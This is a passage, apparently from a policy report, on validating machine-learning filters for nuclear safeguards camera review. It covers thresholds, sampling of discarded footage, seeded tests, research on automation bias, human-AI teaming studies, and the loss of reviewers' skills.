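If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag, including a look at the pictures before and after it, checking the 10,098 flags takes 84 hours. Suppose a lower threshold raises the sensitivity to 99.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. The reviewer then has about 50,100 flags to check, which takes 417 hours. In the extra 333 hours, the reviewer finds an average of 0.9 more relevant items, or one for every 370 extra hours.

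That is more than nine working weeks for one item. The time would be wasted if the item were an ordinary cask move that a seal had also recorded, but worth spending if it were the only sign that a state had removed plutonium. The organisation should therefore set a lower threshold where no other instrument covers the same event, or where the state could make a weapon quickly.

Safeguards researchers generally prefer false alarms to misses, because nobody notices a miss. In an IAEA presentation, *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, Sokolov (2021) notes a "need to penalize false-negatives" in surveillance. A developer can do this during training by counting each missed cask as, say, fifty errors, which leads the model to give doubtful pictures higher scores. But Sokolov also lists false alarms as a problem, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 99 of them may dismiss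 a real one.

To choose the threshold, the organisation needs footage that people have reviewed in full. It should count whole events rather than pictures, since a cask that appears in twelve pictures needs to be flagged in only one of them. It should set the threshold somewhat below the score of the lowest-scoring relevant event, and choose a separate threshold for each camera because each has its own model. The manager who benefits from a smaller workload shouldn't make the choice alone.

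No practical threshold will catch an event that the model scores close to zero, however. Someone has to look among the discards for those.

### What a sample of the discards can show

Euratom's tool dropped 689 of the 700 events in the published example. If one of those was a missed event, an inspector who reviews a random tenth of them, or 69, has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The chance rises only in proportion to the sample, so reviewing half of them gives a one-in-two chance. The table's figures hold only if the inspector recognises a missed event whenever the sample contains one.

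| Dropped events reviewed | Chance of finding the miss if there is only one | Misses still possible after a clean sample, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 10% | up to 27 |
| 150 | 22% | up to 12 |
| 300 | 44% | up to 5 |
| 500 | 73% | up to 2 |
| 655 | 95% | none |

The last column comes from asking how often a sample would contain no misses even though some existed. If there were five among the 689, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none of them is

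389/689 × 388/688 × 387/687 × 386/686 × 385/685 = 0.057.

If the tool had missed five relevant events, a clean result would still turn up 5.7 per cent of the time. That is just above the 5 per cent limit, so the inspector can't rule out five misses. Even if all 11 flagged events were relevant, five misses would mean the tool had missed five of 16 relevant events, or nearly a third.

Pooling samples from many cameras gives a more precise estimate of the average miss rate. But Euratom trains a separate model for each camera, so the average can be low even when one camera's model has a high miss rate.

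### Why a hidden diversion is different

Random sampling does have one strength against an operator who cheats. If inspectors draw the sample after the camera has recorded the footage, the operator can't know in advance which events they will check, and a disguised event is as likely to be in the sample as any other.

A diversion may consist of only one event. Two typical fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor contain roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, and one transport cask can hold several assemblies. A 10 per cent sample would probably miss a diversion that happened in a single event.

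The inspector must also recognise the event, which the operator will have tried to make look ordinary. The event may not be among the 689 at all, because if motion detection produced the original list of 700, an operator who switched off the lamps or blocked the view may have kept it off that list. A random sample that turns up nothing is therefore good evidence that the model makes few accidental misses, but much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden anything.

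### Letting an expert choose what to check

A reviewer who knows the plant can improve on a random sample of the discards. He or she might pick events from nights when the lamps failed, from public holidays, or from days when a radiation reading doesn't fit the declaration. Suppose 69 of the dropped events match such a description, and a hidden move has an even chance of being among them. By checking those 69, the reviewer would find it five times as often as by checking 69 random ones, provided he or she recognised it.

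A sample chosen by the expert depends on a guess about where an operator would hide something, and the operator may choose an ordinary day instead. Such a sample also can't give a miss rate for the rest of the discards. The organisation should draw both a random sample and an expert-chosen one, and keep the results separate. If the expert writes down the reason for each choice before looking, the organisation can later count how many discoveries each reason led to.

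### Seeded tests, and what airports learned from them

In a seeded test, someone secretly places a known example in the data stream to see whether the model and its reviewers catch it. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message reveals the test; otherwise, a message reports the miss.

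In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), the psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger recommended that managers pool many results before judging any one screener. They also found that the library of test images has to be large and representative, because an object's angle and the clutter around it affect how hard it is to spot.

Good results on projected images don't guarantee that people will catch a real attempt. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports already used projected images. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, so the number doesn't measure how well X-ray screeners performed on their own. But their test involved people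 trying to get through, which stored pictures of guns don't reproduce.

For the fuel pond, a tester could insert old footage of a cask from the same camera, or edit a cask into an empty scene. The footage must go through the model before it reaches the reviewer, so that the test covers both. If the model flags all of 60 independent seeded moves, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of moves like those. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the model would have to flag all of about 300 seeded moves.

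The test result applies only to images like the seeded ones. Finding 300 clean white casks in good light is weak evidence that the model would find a covered load in the dark. Some of the seeded images should come from a colleague whose job is to fool the model. The tester also has to check that the model isn't just detecting signs of editing.

Good seeds take time to make, and they put the evidence at risk. An inspectorate must be able to prove that its pictures came from the camera, so the tester should work on a copy of the footage and keep a sealed list of the seeds. Otherwise the inspectorate could mistake a false cask for a real one and report it in a letter to a government.

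### A second, different model

A second program can search what the first one discards. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) describe tools based on multimodal models that let a reviewer search surveillance pictures by typing a description. They tried the tools in a training exercise, where the software processed the pictures overnight. The audience liked the text searches, but the published summary doesn't include a miss rate.

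Running a second model takes little staff time. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) propose processing footage as it arrives at headquarters, so that inspectors don't have to wait for results. The main drawback is extra false alarms. If the second model flagged 3 per cent of the 689 discards, inspectors would have about 21 more events to check, nearly twice the original 11.

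How much a second model helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the first, just as when a person and a model work in parallel. Any model that relies on the same camera will fail in the dark, so a radiation detector may be a better second check than more software.

### Reviewing everything from time to time

Only a full review of the footage can find events that both the model and motion detection missed, but it takes a lot of inspectors' time. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2021 that inspectors at some facilities needed several person-days to review one month of footage. At three person-days a month, reviewing a year of footage would take 36 person-days. Reviewing a single month would take three, but would leave the other eleven months without a full review.

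The organisation should pick the month at random after the year ends, so that the operator can't behave well for that month only. It can also shorten the review with VideoZoom, an older program from the Joint Research Centre that summarises a stream of pictures and lets the inspector zoom in on anything odd. Summaries can hide small details, and people's attention lapses in a full review too, so the result is a good but imperfect reference for checking the model. One month from one camera is still manageable, even though, as Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, people can no longer review all potentially relevant safeguards data without algorithms.

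### Retraining after the facility changes

A model trained for one camera learns that camera's view, so the old miss rate no longer applies if the operator repaints the crane, installs new lamps or starts using another type of cask. At the IAEA's 2020 workshop, Saimir Baci, who had worked on self-driving cars, described how hard it is for an algorithm to distinguish an anomaly from a new kind of normal behaviour. An inspector can often tell which it is by asking the operator what has changed.

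The IAEA's 2025 workshop report recommends quality control of AI outputs "throughout their lifecycle". For a pond camera, this means watching for physical changes and for unexplained shifts in the number of flags. If the model flags three events in six months instead of the usual 11, the plant may have moved fewer casks or the model may have stopped recognising them. Inspectors should review the footage themselves until they know which.

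Retraining requires new labels and another round of validation, and the new model may miss things the old one caught, so the tester should run the earlier seeded tests again. A patient operator could also exploit retraining. If a covered trolley stands beside the pond every day for three months, inspectors may label it as harmless, and the retrained model will discard images of it on the day it carries fuel. Before accepting such a label, an inspector should find out what the trolley is for and look under the cover.

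These checks use up some of the time that the filter saves. If an inspector needs two minutes for each dropped event, reviewing all 689 would take about 23 hours. Suppose the organisation spends four hours reviewing 120 of them, half drawn at random and half chosen by an expert, and another four hours on seeded tests. It should then claim a saving of about 15 hours for the tool.

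## Designing and testing the human check

Checking the discards works only if the inspector recognises a missed event on the screen. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have tested how well people do this when a model has already marked the picture. People overlooked many of the targets that the model had missed, and in some experiments most of them.

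### Searching for a letter

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports the main series of tests. Participants looked at 120 cloudy grey pictures, each with ten scattered letters. In 72 of the pictures, one letter was a T with a centred crossbar. All the other letters had off-centre crossbars, which made them look a little like an L. For each picture, participants had to decide whether it contained a true T. Psychologists often use this task to study visual search because it needs no training but is hard enough that people make mistakes.

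The researchers simulated the model by drawing a blue box around one letter, or leaving the picture unmarked, and telling participants that the boxes came from a machine-learning algorithm that might not always be right. This let them set exactly how often the simulated model was wrong, and in what way. A real model might make its mistakes on pictures that people also find harder, which would make it hard to tell what had caused the people's errors.

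Without boxes, 37 people judged 80 per cent of the pictures correctly and found about 74 per cent of the Ts. In an earlier paper for an IAEA symposium, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, the same team (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) gives these figures as 79 and 72 per cent. Another 208 people did the task with boxes from models that were right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 87 per cent with the worst model and 97 per cent with the best. Even a poor model probably helped because a correct box saves a search, while a box around the wrong letter takes only a glance to reject.

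People did much worse on the pictures that the model got wrong, especially where it had left a T unmarked.

| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy on all pictures | People's accuracy on the model's false alarms | People's accuracy on the model's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

When the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than people who had no model. The fall from 66 to 52 per cent is uncertain because each person saw only four misses at the highest level shown, but a further experiment supports it. When most of the model's errors were misses, people found 46 per cent of them if the model was right 70 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent if it was right 90 per cent.

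The same experiment suggests that a few false alarms keep people alert. When the model was right 90 per cent of the time, people caught 89 per cent of its false alarms if most of its errors were false alarms, but 50 per cent if most were misses. This is another reason to prefer a low threshold, within the limits of what reviewers can check.

The later experiments probably make people look more careless than inspectors would be. Participants earned two dollars and got no feedback. The researchers excluded anyone who judged fewer than 60 per cent of the pictures correctly or failed simple attention checks. This removed more than a third of the people who worked without boxes, but only 12 per cent in the experiment that varied the types of error. Someone who agreed with every box could score 70 to 90 per cent without searching, so the rules may have missed more of the careless participants when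 boxes were shown.

### Cooling towers, novices and experts

The Sandia team also tried a task closer to safeguards work. Participants looked at photographs of real structures and decided whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete kind with a narrow waist. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam. The simulated model was right 80 per cent of the time. Most participants were online workers, whom the researchers treated as novices, and a few were nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

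Gastelum and colleagues report that correct model output helped both novices and experts. Wrong output made novices less accurate than they were with no model, but experts did about as well as they did unaided. Novices seem to have deferred to the model's box when they weren't sure what they were looking at. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report, adds that novices relied on the model more than experts did for the hardest pictures.

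The effect also depended on the task. In the letter search, the model improved accuracy on pictures with and without a target. In the cooling-tower task, accuracy fell on pictures without a tower when the researchers added the model's output, according to Gastelum, Divis and colleagues' *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (2021). *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022) therefore recommends testing a tool in the setting where people will use it.

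The comparison with experts is reassuring, but the researchers call it a small case study. A cooling tower is also easy for a fuel-cycle specialist to recognise. Inspectors sometimes have to assess equipment they don't know well, and the Sandia team expects they may then behave more like novices.

Research on doctors gives a similar but less clear result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses less accurate, although experts and more confident doctors were less likely to follow it. Experts can also err by ignoring correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disorder of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent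 of cases. Experts were more likely than other examiners to abandon a correct first diagnosis even when the software agreed with it.

A later Sandia study simulated the task of deciding whether documents contain classified information. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* reports that accurate suggestions can improve analysts' decisions and inaccurate ones can impair them. None of this work tested inspectors on their own footage.

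### Why people overlook what the model missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking adequately. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one mix. People with the AI misclassified 32 to 35 per cent of those images, compared with 4 per cent among people who worked alone.

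Response times in the letter search suggest that people failed in two ways. Those who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't looked closely at the letter in the box. When the model had missed a T, people who overlooked it generally took about as long as people who found it, so many of them had apparently searched and failed. Telling reviewers to trust the model less may help with the first problem, but it won't make a hidden target easier to see.

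The low-prevalence effect makes that search harder. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, partly because they learn to stop searching sooner. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants looking for tools among other objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. A T was present in 60 per cent of the Sandia pictures, whereas almost all reviewers of pond footage will go their whole careers without seeing a diversion.

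A model that misses fewer casks can make the problem worse. A reviewer regularly finds missed casks in the unmarked footage if the model misses one in ten, and so has a reason to keep looking. If the model misses only one in a thousand, the reviewer may search for months without finding any.

Checking a box is also much less work than searching an unmarked picture. In the letter task, a person could check a box by looking at one letter, but had to look at up to ten to be sure that an unmarked picture had no T. Similarly, if a night at the pond is unflagged, the reviewer has to search everything recorded that night to confirm that nothing happened.

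The IAEA's safeguards department has said it has zero tolerance for false negatives in some machine-learning tools, according to Gastelum and colleagues. An organisation can't meet that standard by having a person check the model's output, because people overlook many of the same items the model misses.

### Whether a person and a model together beat either alone

Many proposals to keep a "human in the loop" assume that a person and a model together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this assumption by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

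People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Both findings have held up in the same team's continually updated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Across 1,955 results, it found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

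The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment in the review illustrate this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
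| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. An older experiment with a real detection program partly supports this. Deza, Surana and Eckstein, in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, asked 120 people to find armed figures in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Only observers who were good at finding the figures did better than the program, and the weaker ones didn't surpass it even with its help.

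These averages should be applied with caution because the experiments varied widely and many participants were students or online workers. A manager also can't choose the better of the person and the AI without first finding out which it is. Almost all the experiments gave the person the final decision on the whole task, and only three assigned separate parts of it to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a small average gain, but with so few results it could easily be chance.

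The results support dividing the work at the pond by task. A model may well be better than a tired reviewer at spotting casks, so letting a reviewer freely dismiss its detections may reduce accuracy. The reviewer is likely to be better at explaining why the hall was busy on a holiday, and the model's output is more likely to help with that task.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Medicine has tested people and AI working together at a scale that safeguards can't match. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an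 artificial intelligence model* describes.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading load fell by 44 per cent.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next round. Counting them is the closest screening comes to counting missed cancers, though some may have grown since the examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, which it narrowly did, but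 it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers, up from 73.8 per cent, and still correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. These results from ordinary clinical work show that the losses in the laboratory experiments aren't inevitable.

However, MASAI doesn't support using a model as a filter. At least one radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, whereas Euratom's tool removes most events from the reviewer's list. The trial compared one or two radiologists using AI to two radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it couldn't measure how much the radiologists added.

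A software upgrade made the program better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but not those they had missed. On Norwegian data, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed, the share hardly changed, going from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. A surveillance model could improve in the same way, matching reviewers' judgements more often while still missing what they miss.

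### What changes when someone is hiding the event

Screening programmes learn about many of the cases they miss within two years, because the women become ill. An inspectorate may never learn about a missed diversion. It can find evidence of some misses by checking old footage whenever a seal, a radiation detector or a later inspection reveals an event, but this won't count diversions that were never revealed.

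A tumour also can't study the software. An operator who wants to remove fuel can look for conditions in which the model fails, and the average benefit of the model then becomes a poor guide. Suppose a person without a model would find the hidden event with probability *h*. With a model, the person finds it with probability *c* if the model flags it and *u* if the model leaves it unmarked. If *q* is the chance that the model flags the event, the model helps only when

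*qc* + (1 − *q*)*u* > *h*, or *q* > (*h* − *u*) / (*c* − *u*).

In the letter search, people alone found about 74 per cent of the targets. When a model marked targets for them, they found nearly all of the correctly marked ones, say 99 per cent, and 52 per cent of those that a 90-per-cent-accurate model had left unmarked. With these values, people find more targets with the model than alone only if *q*, the share of targets it marks, is above 47 per cent. If an operator could disguise a cask well enough to push *q* below that level, reviewers would be more likely to miss the cask with the model than without it.

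If reviewers found 66 per cent of the unmarked targets, as they did with the less accurate model, the limit would fall to 24 per cent. If the model filtered the footage so that reviewers saw only what it had marked, *u* would be zero and the limit would rise to 75 per cent. These numbers come from a letter game and shouldn't be used for a real pond. A reviewer facing a whole year of footage may find far less than 74 per cent of the targets unaided, and the model would then compare more favourably. The organisation has to measure *h*, *c* and *u* with its own staff.

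### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to protect reviewers' judgement is to ask for it before showing them the model's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied whether people received AI support before or after they judged a case. Incorrect support made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had a similar result.

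Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, offers supporting experience from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so the AI couldn't influence the first reading. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional method.

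Having analysts answer before they see the score is too slow for every picture, but it suits candidate sites for undeclared plants and discrepancies that might lead to a letter. The software should record the analyst's first answer before it reveals the score, and keep both answers if the analyst changes it.

For camera footage, the organisation could mix flagged events and sampled discards in one batch and remove the flags, so the reviewer wouldn't know which events the model had flagged. In Euratom's published example, 11 flagged events and a sample of 69 discards would make a batch of 80. Relevant events would also make up a larger share of the batch than of a sample of discards alone, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Nobody seems to have tested this in safeguards, but a test would need few resources.

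### Confidence, explanations and warnings

Developers often propose showing the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but the average may hide a difference between useful and useless confidence scores. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), researchers gave people advice from several AIs, each correct 66 per cent of the time, whose confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the scores did this, the more likely a person and an AI together were to do better than either did alone.

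Before showing reviewers a model's confidence scores, a manager should check old cases to see whether its wrong answers had lower scores than its right ones. The same check should cover disguised events, because a model may be very confident that a pond is empty when someone has covered the cask. If a tool displays scores only for flagged events, the reviewer won't see any sign of doubt about the rest, so it may help to mark some doubtful items faintly. Matzen and colleagues suggest marking possible targets even when the model's confidence is fairly low.

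Explanations have a mixed record too. The Sandia researchers cite studies in which people ignored them or overtrusted the model because of them. Reviewers are likely to get more from facts they can check, such as the time the lamps failed or the end date of the refuelling.

The wording of instructions can affect how many of a model's misses people find. When the Sandia team told participants to watch for targets the model had missed, they still found only about 30 per cent of them. The team told other participants that correctly identifying the pictures without a T was the most important part of the task, whatever the model showed. With a model that was right 70 per cent of the time, this group found 51 per cent of the misses, compared with 28 per cent for people told that all pictures mattered equally. This group also spent longer on the unmarked pictures.

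An inspectorate can give reviewers a specific task. "Confirm that nothing left the hall between midnight and four" is better than a warning that "the model may miss casks", because reviewers have to look at the footage to complete the task but can agree with the warning and carry on as before.

### Displays for novices and experts

Gastelum and colleagues recommend different models or displays for people with different levels of experience. They expect a novice who doubts a flag to ask a colleague, who can correct a false alarm and teach the novice something. Nobody asks about an event the model left unmarked. They therefore prefer false alarms to misses for both novices and experienced people, even though both kinds of error harmed novices.

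Software can both help and mislead inexperienced people most, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes for chest and breast X-rays. A novice's display might therefore show a reference picture beside each flag and require a second opinion before the novice dismisses the flag. An expert could start with an unmarked picture and call up the boxes afterwards. These designs are reasonable to test, though the Sandia experiments didn't compare them.

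The organisation should decide separately for each task who counts as a novice. An inspector with twenty years at power reactors may be a novice at a fuel-reprocessing plant. Seniority isn't a reason to withhold help, since experienced emergency doctors in the chest X-ray study gained a great deal from the software on subtle cases.

### Limits on workload

An AI model that saves work on average can still make some of the remaining work harder. *Human and Machine* analyses this with a mathematical model of a person with limited attention who receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. In this model, the machine's input always improves overall accuracy but can increase false positives and mental effort. According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases workload for people*, effort rises most when people are short of time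 or multitasking, which is when managers are most tempted to bring in a machine.

This is a theoretical result, but the Sandia researchers describe an experiment that is consistent with it. People had to track a target while an automated system monitored for faults. They did worse when the system gave many false alarms than when it missed some faults, because they had to stop and evaluate every alert.

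Reviewers should therefore handle a limited number of flags per session and do no other task during it. There is no good evidence for a particular limit. The organisation can set one by placing seeded tests early and late in the session and seeing when performance drops. If there are more flags than the limit allows, it should add reviewers or accept a delay. Raising the flagging threshold to fit the available staff would hide the staff shortage, because the system would discard items that reviewers would otherwise have checked.

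### Comparing the person, the model and both

An organisation can test its own arrangement before it relies on it:

1. Collect clips from footage that people have reviewed in full, and add staged events, including some designed to fool the model. None should come from the model's training data.
2. Keep relevant clips rare. With 180 real events and one relevant clip in 20, the test needs 3,600 clips. At 20 seconds each, one pass takes 20 hours, which several reviewers can share. A share of one in 20 is still far too high to be realistic, but one in 10,000 would require 1.8 million clips.
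3. Divide the clips into two matched sets. Half the reviewers judge the first set alone and the second with the model, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody sees a clip twice. Within each half, some reviewers should start with the model and some without, because people improve with practice. Deza and colleagues used a similar design to separate practice from the effect of the program.
4. Run the model alone on all the clips, at the threshold it will have in service.
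5. Record every answer, the time it took and the reviewer's experience with that kind of facility. Reviewers shouldn't learn the results until the test is over.
6. Report ordinary and disguised events separately, and report false alarms as well as misses. Weight the two kinds of error by the harm they would do, using weights chosen before the test.

The organisation needs about 72 independent judgements of disguised events in each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 74 to 52 per cent. It will need more if many judgements come from the same reviewer or the same few events.

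The results might look like this invented example.

| | Ordinary events found | Disguised events found | All events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75 of 100 | 60 of 80 | 135 of 180 |
| Model alone | 98 of 100 | 8 of 80 | 106 of 180 |
| Both together | 99 of 100 | 44 of 80 | 143 of 180 |

Reviewers found 16 fewer disguised events with the model than without it. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss this and choose the combination. The organisation could keep the model for ordinary cask moves and have people review some periods without any marks. It should then test that arrangement with new clips, and repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the model or changes the display.

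## Keeping expertise when routine review disappears

Reviewers who take such a test in its first year will have learned their job on complete footage. If the organisation repeats the test ten years later, many reviewers may never have watched a full week of footage from the pond, and they may find fewer events without the model than their predecessors did. The model would then look better by comparison, even if it hadn't improved.

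### What ordinary footage teaches

An inspector who checks 700 events every six months, as in Euratom's published example, sees 4,200 in three years. Nearly all are harmless, but the inspector learns from them how the crane usually moves and who is normally in the hall. With the new tool, the same inspector closely checks 66 events in three years. These are a poor guide to what is normal, because the model selected them for being relevant. The British analysts whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed had also learned what was normal by reading routine reports.

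An experiment at Sandia suggests that a tool can narrow what people take in. *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes how 60 employees toured an industrial building with a guide who pointed out eight landmarks. People who carried a map could later point towards the landmarks more accurately than people who had never seen one, but they took longer to recognise things along the route that nobody had told them to remember. They weren't significantly less accurate at recognising these things, so the experiment is only weak evidence that carrying a map made people take in less.

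### Veterans, newcomers and the organisation

Veterans can get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn the skill. The term "deskilling" covers both, but some medical researchers use it only for veterans and call the newcomers' problem "never-skilling", as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains. Newcomers can also learn the wrong thing. If the model never flags covered trolleys, someone who learned the job from its output may think covered trolleys are harmless.

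An organisation can also forget why its rules exist. Suppose inspectors have to look under the cover of any trolley before they label it harmless, because a colleague once made a bad mistake. Once everyone who remembers the mistake has left, the rule looks like a waste of time, and a short-staffed manager may drop it. Testing the inspectors wouldn't reveal this loss, since they could all still be good at spotting casks.

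*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes veterans' loss of skill as the most visible kind because their scores drop. It also describes this loss as the simplest to reverse in principle, by restoring the practice. But the drop is visible only if someone keeps scores of unaided work, and newcomers have no earlier score to compare with.

### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off, so the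 doctors still did many procedures without it. The researchers compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months before the centres introduced AI.

The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

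The study has serious weaknesses, many of which its authors acknowledge. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to explain the drop. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

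*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures didn't fall significantly. The first is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because the average number of adenomas per patient still dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 per cent, which is almost the same proportion as in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas per patient, the more dangerous kind, didn't drop at all, which is harder to reconcile with a loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 50 of these before and 40 after, so a real fall could have gone undetected.

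With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That is more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4 per cent they found before they started using it, though both differences could be due to chance. A lower rate even with AI could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who work without it in those trials may have become worse through using it at other times. In their reply to critics, they call their study "hypothesis-generating".

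A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of their 5,013 colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
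|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may not have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

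The timing of the measurements may also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, which looks more like a change of habit than a lost ability. They discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but improvement from three years of practice could have masked a loss of skill.

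One disputed study supports the claim that AI makes experts worse, and two imperfect studies count against it. This evidence doesn't establish the claim, but it gives an organisation good reason to measure how well its own reviewers work without AI.

### Which skills fade, and which never form

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last much better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), researchers had pilots fly with different amounts of automation switched off. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the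 aircraft is "flat-out intellectual work". His team thinks pilots may keep this skill if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies.

If reviewers' skills fade the way pilots' do, a veteran who hasn't seen raw footage for years will still recognise a cask, but is more likely to lose track of what has recently happened at the plant and what should happen next. Reviewers need that knowledge to notice that a busy hall on a holiday is unusual.

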